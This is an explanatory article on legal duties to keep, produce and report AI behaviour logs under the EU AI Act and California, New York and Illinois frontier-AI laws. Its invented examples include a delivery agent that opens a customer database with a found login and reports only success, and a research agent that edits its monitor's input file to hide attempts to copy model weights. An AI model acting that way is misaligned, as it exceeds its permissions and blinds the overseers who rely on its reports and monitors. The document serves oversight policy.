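# Mandatory reporting of AI behaviour logs to supervisory authorities

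## What is a monitoring channel, and what is in a behaviour log?

Some laws require companies to record what their AI systems do, and some also require them to send part of that record to a supervisory authority, a public body that can enforce the reporting duty. The record, called a behaviour log, is an automatic, time-stamped account of what an AI system received, produced and did. A monitoring channel is the route the law prescribes for sending logs, or reports drawn from them, to the authority.

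Engineers have long kept software logs to trace faults. Regulators have more reason to want these logs now that companies use AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the January 2025 release of OpenAI's Operator as a turning point because it could order groceries and book flights by clicking and typing in a web browser. Kolt thinks people who delegate tasks to such agents will know less about how the work is going than the agents do, a problem economists know well from other kinds of delegation. The usual remedy is monitoring, but Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring can keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Companies have also adopted agents faster than they have developed ways to supervise them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*,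 cite a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature model for governing them.

A monitoring channel carries what the law requires the company itself to send. A public incident database draws instead on news stories and voluntary submissions, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such databases lack activity logs. A whistleblower line carries what an individual employee chooses to disclose.

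### The parties

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Under Article 3, a provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The supervisory authority is usually a national market surveillance authority, although the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An affected person, a term Article 3 mentions but does not define, is someone whose data the system handles or whose life its decisions influence, and who may never have used it.

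*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" differently from the AI Act. In the paper, it means the company that operates a system and serves it to users, such as Microsoft when it builds OpenAI's models into its products. Under the Act, that company would often be a provider, and its business customer would be the deployer.

### A delivery agent's log

Suppose a lamp shop, the deployer, uses an agent to arrange its deliveries. A software company, the provider, built the agent and runs it on its own servers. Each morning the agent reads the list of orders and books couriers, which is all the shop has authorised it to do. The shop also has a customer database with phone numbers, purchase histories and notes on complaints. The agent has no permission to open this database, but it can read a settings file that contains a working login.

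One morning's log might look like this. A "tool call" is any use the agent makes of other software.

| No. | Time | Kind of entry | Content | Permission on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Input | Agent version 3.2 starts. Manager's instruction: book couriers for today's 14 orders | Order list; courier bookings |
| 2 | 09:00:05 | Tool call | Reads order list; receives 14 orders | Order list |
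| 3 | 09:00:41 | Tool call | Requests courier quotes; 13 arrive, one fails because order 1187 has no phone number | Courier bookings |
| 4 | 09:00:44 | Reasoning | Phone number missing; customer database may have it | |
| 5 | 09:00:46 | Tool call | Opens customer database with the login from the settings file; database accepts it | None |
| 6 | 09:00:47 | Tool call | Searches by the postcode of order 1187; receives 212 customer records | None |
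| 7 | 09:01:30 | Tool call | Books 14 couriers; sends the missing phone number to the courier firm | Courier bookings |
| 8 | 09:01:33 | Output | Message to manager: all 14 deliveries booked | |
| 9 | 09:20:10 | Alert | Provider's routine access check flags entry 5 | |
| 10 | 09:34:00 | Human intervention | Manager cancels the login and stops the agent | |

The message in entry 8 is true, but a manager who read only that message would think the morning had gone well, because the problem appears in the intermediate entries. This is why Ezell and colleagues want an activity log to cover the inputs and outputs of every component of an agent: the instructions from developer and user, material from outside such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the filters and connecting code around it. They also want timestamps, identifiers and the exact version of the system, since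 an investigator needs to know which version was running to re-run an incident or group incidents with the same cause. They caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action, so entry 4 is only a clue to the cause.

Many real logs hold much less. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for software records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still a development draft in April 2026, includes fields in a tool-call record for the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the search terms or other arguments, the result and any error. The arguments and the result are optional. The conventions advise against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*,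 adds fields for the agent's identifier and version, the model and the conversation.

With those default settings, the shop's log would show that version 3.2 called a database tool twice without error. It would omit the manager's instruction, the reasoning, the postcode search and the 212 records. The tool-call format also has no field for permissions, so entry 5 would look as ordinary as entry 2.

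Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed 90 studies of agent logs. Logging tools commonly capture inputs, outputs and running data such as timing and cost, but fewer capture reasoning or permissions. They say this is because software can observe an input or an output directly, but someone has to build the link between an action and the permission that covers it. If the original log lacks that link, analysts can only guess at it later.

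Several recent papers propose ways to fill the gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each record include the outcome of the permission check, the rule the check matched and the approval status. For human interventions, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard from the non-profit OWASP, under which the record should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision. Entry 10 doesn't meet this standard, because "manager" could be anyone with the manager's password. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that different readers need different views of the same record. An auditor needs the policy versions in force and any overrides, while an affected person should see only the action that involved them, the claimed basis for it, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

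Which software writes the log also matters. Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed build logging into the agent's own software, which has direct access to the instruction and the reasoning. Others record from outside, where the agent connects to another system. In the example, the customer database could keep its own record of the login and the search, though that record would not explain why they happened. The courier firm would have a record of the bookings. Few methods combine inside and outside records, although comparing the two is an obvious way to look for missing entries.

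*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns responsibility for building the logging system to developers, and for configuring it for their own setting and protecting the logs to deployers. When several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them must keep the records coherent.

The format is also unsettled. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an upcoming international standard with common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that this standard had reached the final draft stage and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment.

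### Four duties

A law can impose four duties concerning a log like the shop's: to keep it, to produce it on request, to report an event, and to send a continuous feed. These duties are easy to confuse, but they give an authority very different views of the same morning's events. The delivery agent would probably not count as a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, which uses that term for systems in categories such as recruitment or credit scoring and applies its strictest duties for permitted uses to them. The example therefore shows how each duty works, not what the law now requires of a lamp shop.

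A duty to keep the log does not require anyone to send it to the authority. The ten entries stay on the provider's or the shop's servers for as long as the law demands, and the length of that period determines whether an investigation is possible. Without a legal minimum, companies set their own retention periods. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

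If the company must produce the log on request, the authority may see all ten entries, but only after it asks, which could be weeks or months later. It also needs a reason to ask. The 212 customers can't know that the agent retrieved their records, so a complaint is unlikely unless the buyer behind order 1187 wonders how the courier got the phone number. What the authority sees also depends on what the company chose to log. The AI Act gives authorities this kind of right for high-risk systems, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the Act prescribes no minimum content for these logs, except for remote biometric identification.

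Under a duty to report events, the provider has to act first. Once the 09:20 alert reaches its staff, they must judge whether the event meets the legal threshold and, if it does, send the authority a report before a deadline. The authority would then learn of the breach hours or days later, from the provider's own account. Ezell and colleagues suggest that such a report include the exact model and system version, a description of the tools involved, and log extracts without the sensitive parts. The provider would keep the complete log for investigators who ask for it. It could also pseudonymise the extracts by replacing names and other identifiers with codes that can be reversed only with separately held information.

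The authority receives nothing if the event falls below the threshold. The AI Act's term for a reportable event is "serious incident". The 2024 text covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers could argue over whether 212 wrongly opened customer records fall under the fundamental-rights category. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and applies it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. If the database had refused the login at 09:00:46, the event would have been a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

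In a continuous feed, the company's systems send log data automatically, as they produce it or at short fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Nobody has to request the data or judge whether a threshold has been met. If the systems send entries immediately, the authority has entry 5 more than half an hour before the manager stops the agent; with hourly sending, it has the entries by ten o'clock. It also receives logs of every uneventful morning from every other shop that uses the agent, including all their customers' addresses. Entry 5 differs from a routine call only in its empty permission field, so the authority would need software to detect this, and the provider would need to have logged permissions.

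A feed can carry less information than this. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the information is from how much of it the authority can access. The authority might receive summary statistics, records without identities, or records with them. It might have access to everything, to the results of approved searches, or only to particular records for which it has shown a compelling need. They recommend giving the authority the least information that serves its legitimate purpose. For the delivery agent, that could be a daily count of tool calls that had no permission on file. If the count rose from zero to two, the authority would have grounds to request the log without the company having shared any customer's name.

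### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

The four duties concern what reaches an authority. In January 2024, Chan and colleagues set out a framework for an earlier step, deciding what to collect, and later work has built on it. They aim for visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They assess three measures.

Agent identifiers show the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. Someone has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies the particular agent. The identifier can come with a short "agent card" that lists details such as the agent's permissions, past incidents and the companies responsible. The courier firm could then tell that booking 1187 came from version 3.2 acting for the lamp shop. A database that required such a card might have refused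 the agent access at entry 5, even with a valid login.

Real-time monitoring is automated analysis of an agent's activity as it happens. It lets the company running the agent, or the company whose tool the agent is using, flag or block a harmful step, and it does not require anyone to store a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message instantly without the app keeping a chat history. In the shop's case, a monitor would receive the attempted database call at 09:00:46, compare it with the two permissions on file, find no match, block the call and discard the contents, keeping at most a one-line alert.

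The distinction matters to business customers who do not want their confidential material on someone else's servers. Some cloud companies were already offering them language models without logging, provided the companies could monitor for abuse in real time, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. The distinction also matters for a monitoring channel, because a company that stores nothing could still send the authority an alert that its monitor had blocked an agent from opening a database, but the authority could not reconstruct what led up to the attempt.

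This kind of monitoring also requires behaviour to be judged immediately. Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to detecting breaches of clear rules, such as exceeding limits on tools, permissions or usage, or leaking sensitive information, though it can also flag anomalies. A hiring agent that gradually skews a company's workforce might never break such a rule.

For harms like that, they turn to activity logs, their term for records of an agent's inputs and outputs that investigators can examine afterwards. These can range from summaries or samples to records of every action. Investigators can learn more from fuller logs, but these cost more to store, take more expertise to read and expose more about users. Some logs may have to be kept after the agent stops running, since its effects can surface later or a user may start a second agent to continue its work.

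Chan and colleagues wanted more research before any of the three measures was adopted, above all on privacy and on the power that such data would give to governments and large companies. The measures work best when a company runs the agent for its users, because the company can already see the agent's inputs and outputs. If the lamp shop downloaded a model and ran it on its own computer, no provider would see them. Chan and colleagues suggested that cloud companies and tool providers could then supply some visibility, though this would let a few large firms observe a great deal of other people's business. In the shop's case, the only outside company to see any of the agent's activity would be the courier firm, which would see 14 bookings and a phone number.

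## What must be logged and handed over under EU law?

Software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, but the lamp shop's delivery agent probably is not. Annex III lists recruitment among the high-risk uses, along with exam marking, asylum decisions and several others. Annex I adds AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

For these systems the Act imposes three of the four duties: companies must keep logs, give authorities access to them on request, and report serious incidents. No article requires a continuous feed. Most of the duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed the core rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to its recitals, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards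 were late and member states were slow to set up their supervisory and testing arrangements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have already had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

### Keeping logs and producing them

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and major modifications, support the provider's own monitoring, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment did not change the article's wording.

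The provider has to work out which entries serve those purposes. A recruitment system would be hard to monitor without a record of the time, the software version, the application and the resulting score. It is much less clear whether the log must also show why an applicant scored badly. The Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. That list covers when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Recital 71, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, says that records should make a system traceable throughout its lifetime, but it doesn't list any fields. Technical standards are supposed to supply more of the detail.

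Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Banks and other financial institutions store the logs with the records they already keep under financial law.

Six months is short compared with the ten years for which a provider must keep its technical documentation. An authority investigating a two-year-old hiring decision might therefore find a full description of the system's design but no record of what the system did that day.

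The words "under their control" also matter. If the provider runs the recruitment system on its own servers, it will hold the applicants' scores, while the employer may have little more than a record of whom it invited to interview. If the employer runs the software on its own machines, the provider may hold no logs at all.

When a competent authority makes a reasoned request, Article 21 requires the provider to give it access to the automatically generated logs, but only if the provider controls them. The provider must also supply whatever information and documents the authority needs to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 21 sets no deadline, and "access" could mean a copy of the files or a supervised look at them. Under Article 78, authorities must keep what they obtain confidential.

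Article 21 covers only the provider's logs. To get the employer's logs, an authority would have to rely on the employer's general duty to cooperate as a deployer under Article 26(12) or on its own market surveillance powers under Article 74. Those powers come from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, which lets authorities demand documents and data from companies and inspect their premises. Article 74 extends the powers to everyone the AI Act regulates, including deployers.

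Article 74 also gives authorities some powers specific to AI. Where their work requires it, they can have full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, through a remote software connection if appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have already exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. A remote connection could technically carry live logs too, but this power covers development material and doesn't let authorities monitor the system in use.

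### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to have a post-market monitoring system. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, to check that it still complies with the Act. For a recruitment system, this might involve comparing scores across groups of applicants every month. The provider does not have to hand over the results unless an authority asks for them or they reveal something reportable.

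The provider must describe this work in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Under the original Act, the Commission had to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months before their main duties begin.

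Providers and deployers must report some risks before anyone has been harmed. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate immediately and inform the authority. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think normal use of the system may create such a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. These duties can bring some near misses to an authority's attention, but only if the company recognises the risk.

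Article 73 applies once harm has occurred. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

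- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for any other serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report and doesn't require the provider to attach logs to either version. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, it must inform the authorities before making the change.

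The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of the incident immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

Providers will report some incidents under other EU laws instead of the AI Act. Providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law need to report only fundamental-rights infringements under Article 73, and the same limit applies to AI in medical devices. AI Act reports alone would therefore give authorities an incomplete picture of the harm that AI systems cause.

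The penalties depend on which duty is breached. A provider or deployer that fails to keep its logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a deployer that conceals a serious incident, because Article 99 lists all of the deployer's duties under Article 26. Article 99 does not list Article 73, so each member state decides how to punish a provider that fails to report a serious incident. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

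Organisations that use remote biometric identification on recorded material, for instance to find a suspect in stored video, must send annual reports on their use of it to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. They can leave out sensitive police information and cover several deployments in one report. These yearly summaries are the closest the Act comes to routine reporting.

### When the report goes to the AI Office

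Under the 2026 amendment, some incident reports go to the Commission's AI Office. Under the new Article 75, the office supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several categories, including AI in products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, and certain systems of police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

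Providers supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to that office, with the same deadlines. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. Under the ordinary procedure, the report goes directly to the authority in the country where the harm occurred.

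The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works, and retain any data and documents needed to check compliance. An early retention order could save logs that the company would otherwise delete after six months. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, so the ceiling of €15 million or 3% does apply to failing to report to it.

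### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Some of the most serious incidents may involve a model that no one has classified as high-risk, because it has no single intended use. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities could have a large impact across the EU. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

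Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and to report, "without undue delay", the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent of Articles 12 and 19, so these providers must document incidents but have no general duty to keep logs for six months. A company that deletes its users' conversations after 30 days and discovers an incident on day 40 may have to reconstruct events from whatever records remain.

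The number of days comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to filing a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. Article 73 has no equivalent of the five-day limit, which covers cases such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

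The final report should include a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that contributed to them. A company can write that description without sending the original log entries.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of doing so. The Commission has published a template for serious incident reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for lawyers to advise delay.

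It is less certain which events the duty covers. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Even without a report, the Commission can use Article 91 to request, through the AI Office, a model provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request could cover logs if the provider has kept them. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, and can request access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict,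 withdraw or recall a model.

Before using these powers, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue, a less formal exchange with the provider. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### What applies in December 2026

The various start dates are easy to mix up, partly because older guides to the Act still give the original ones.

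| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
| The Commission's powers to demand information from model providers and fine them (Articles 91–93 and 101) | 2 August 2026 |
| Post-market monitoring, incident reporting and market surveillance for high-risk systems (Articles 72–75) | 2 August 2026, though possibly with no systems to apply to yet |
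| Logging, log storage and access for Annex III systems, such as recruitment (Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The third row is difficult because the amendment postponed the relevant parts of Chapter III of the Act, which contains the rules on logging and access, but not Chapter IX, which contains those on monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, therefore lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same start date for incident reporting.

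These articles probably do not bind anyone yet. They apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion, because it applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if the system's design changes significantly after them. On that wording, the provider of a recruitment system now on sale has no duty to report a serious incident, even though the article that creates the duty has formally started to apply. A cautious provider might report anyway, but its customers have no duty yet to tell it about incidents, and neither side has to keep the logs that would explain them.

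Under Article 111(2), a provider that puts a recruitment system on the market in November 2027 could keep it outside the logging rules for years, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law for Annex I products gives equivalent protection. It can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the ones on logging and access.

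Providers also lack final guidance on Article 73. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template for high-risk systems, and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Companies therefore still have only the draft to rely on when working out what makes an incident "serious" and how Article 73 fits with their reporting duties under other EU laws.

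### A recruitment incident in 2028

This invented example is set in 2028, when all the rules for recruitment systems apply. A Spanish software company, the provider, sells a system that ranks job applications. It built the system on another company's general-purpose model, so national authorities supervise the system. An Austrian warehouse operator, the deployer, uses it to choose whom to interview. The provider's servers log each application, the software version and the score, and the deployer logs its recruiters' decisions.

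On 1 March the provider installs an update that gives very low scores to applicants with an employment gap of more than a year. Many of them are women returning from parental leave. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment, so the companies treat the result as an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, which makes it a serious incident with a fifteen-day reporting limit.

| Date in 2028 | Who does what | What moves |
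|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The provider puts the system on the market | Nothing |
| 1 March | The provider installs the faulty update; both companies' logs record the effects | Nothing |
| 3 April | The employer notices the pattern, stops using the system, and informs first the provider and then the Austrian authority (Article 26) | A notice |
| 4 April | The employer gives the provider its record of recruiters' decisions to help find the cause (Article 72) | Raw logs, but only between the companies |
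| 7 April | The provider concludes that the update is the likely cause and sends the Austrian authority an incomplete first report (Article 73) | A report |
| 7 April | The authority informs the Commission and the Austrian equality body | A notice |
| 14 April | The authority's seven days for taking measures end | Possibly an order to the provider |
| 18 April | The fifteen-day limit for the provider's report would have expired | Nothing |
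| 20 April | The authority makes a reasoned request, and the provider gives it access to the scores from 1 March to 3 April (Article 21) | Raw logs |
| 12 May | The provider sends the complete report | A report |
| 1 September | The six-month minimum ends for the logs of 1 March | Nothing |

The authority sees its first raw log entry on 20 April, seven weeks after the faulty update, and only because it asked. Until then, it has only what one of the companies involved wrote about the events. If it had found that account convincing, it might have closed the case without looking at a log. The employer's exchange with the provider on 4 April is also optional. Article 72 says deployers may supply data, and the two companies would normally settle the details in their contract.

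Timing could also have left the authority without evidence. If the employer had noticed the pattern in October, the provider could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first weeks after the update, unless another law required it to keep them. The authority would then have had the scores from later applicants, but not those from before the update that would show what had changed.

If employers in several other countries had used the same update, the incident might have counted as a widespread infringement, in which case the provider would have had to report by 5 April, before it knew the cause. If the provider had developed the underlying model itself, it would have reported to the AI Office, which would have passed the information to the Spanish authority, even though the applicants were in Austria.

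If the Austrian authority found that the fault lay in the other company's model, and couldn't get the information it needed to finish its investigation, Article 75(3) would let it ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office would then have 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. If the provider had put the system on the market in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the first dispute would have been over whether the 1 March update was a significant change in design. If it wasn't, none of the steps in the table would have been compulsory.

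The employer must tell the rejected applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. They can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 and ask the employer to explain the system's role in its decision under Article 86, but the AI Act doesn't give them a right to see the logs. The equality body can obtain the documents it needs for its work. Since the 2026 amendment, it has to ask the market surveillance authority for them, and the authority requests any it doesn't already have from the provider or the employer.

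## What must frontier developers report in the United States?

The American laws described here would not cover the recruitment company in the last example, because California, New York and Illinois impose their reporting duties on frontier developers. Congress has passed no equivalent federal law. All three states require a developer to report certain events, but none requires it to send the behaviour logs that recorded them.

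California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who the state laws cover

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for its own reporting rules, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

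Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments, and the act's penalties apply only to them. A well-funded laboratory with a very powerful model but little revenue must therefore report an incident, but the act sets no fine if it fails to do so.

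New York has a similar scheme. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough, and the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act closer to California's. They also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. California's emergency agency has no comparable general power over frontier developers, so New York is the state most likely to add detail to the reporting duty without a new law.

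Illinois uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Under SB 315, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, frontier developers generally must report incidents, while other duties, such as the annual audit, apply only to large ones. Some law-firm guides instead describe the whole law as applying only to large developers.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

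SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

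The second item depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

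The fourth item is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. It has an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, since developers would otherwise have to report deception they had provoked on purpose. It also depends the most on logs. A death would probably be discovered without them, but a developer may be unable to discover that a model has disabled a monitor unless it has a record of the model's actions that the model could not alter.

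New York and Illinois largely follow this definition. The three laws differ more in their reporting deadlines and in who receives the reports.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. According to Brookings, they have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, which could be the police. In New York, developers have 72 hours to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Illinois Senate Democrats say the limit falls to 24 hours for the most urgent incidents.

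In a hypothetical case, staff at a large frontier developer discover on the morning of Monday 1 February 2027 that a research agent has been editing the file its monitoring program reads. The edits hid 40 attempts to copy a model's weights to another server. No test was set up to provoke this, and the staff conclude that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If all three laws apply, the company has until Thursday morning to report to New York and Illinois, and until 16 February to report to California. It will probably write one account for the earlier deadline and send it to all three states.

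That account can be very short. The codified text of SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, calls for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the event, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. IRMI, an insurance research publisher, lists the same four items for New York. In the invented case, these items could fit on a single page. The log would show the agent's instructions, each of the 40 attempts and each edit to the file, but the states would receive those entries only if the company chose to attach them.

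SB 53 also has no equivalent of Article 21 of the EU AI Act, which lets an authority demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request. California's attorney general could seek a developer's logs by subpoena or in a lawsuit. American courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation, so the developer could not safely delete the February logs after reporting them. But SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping behaviour logs, so the company may have already deleted, under its ordinary schedule, the logs from December, when the agent may have started editing the file.

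In California, the company may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The EU's code of practice is stricter on this point, since its signatories commit to updates and a final report.

The California and New York systems also accept reports from the public. Members of the public will rarely have the developer's logs, and their reports do not replace the developer's duty to file its own.

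A developer that fails to report can face these penalties:

| State | Maximum civil penalty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers | Attorney general |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Attorney general, with enforcement powers also for the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |

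The New York amounts come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, published when Hochul signed the original act. For Illinois, Hoodline (2026) cites the bill text for both the amounts and the attorney general's exclusive right to seek them. McDermott also names the emergency agency as an enforcer of SB 315, though that may not mean the agency can seek fines.

These penalties are small for the companies involved. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold for being "large", a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for model providers is at least 3% of annual revenue. A frontier developer is more likely to worry about the publicity and lawsuits that could follow if it hid an incident.

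### Reports that do not wait for an incident

Large frontier developers must also report even when nothing has gone wrong. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes a duty to share assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use with the Office of Emergency Services every three months. The act lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, developers send summaries of these assessments. Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) describe a similar duty in SB 315, under which developers regularly send summaries to the state's emergency agency.

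"Internal use" here means the developer's own use of a model, for example to write code or run experiments, which may begin months before the public can use it. The research agent in the invented case would belong in such a summary even if the company decided that the event was not a critical safety incident. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to routine monitoring of AI behaviour, but they are far from continuous. The company assesses its own risk, decides which observations matter, and condenses the result before the state sees anything.

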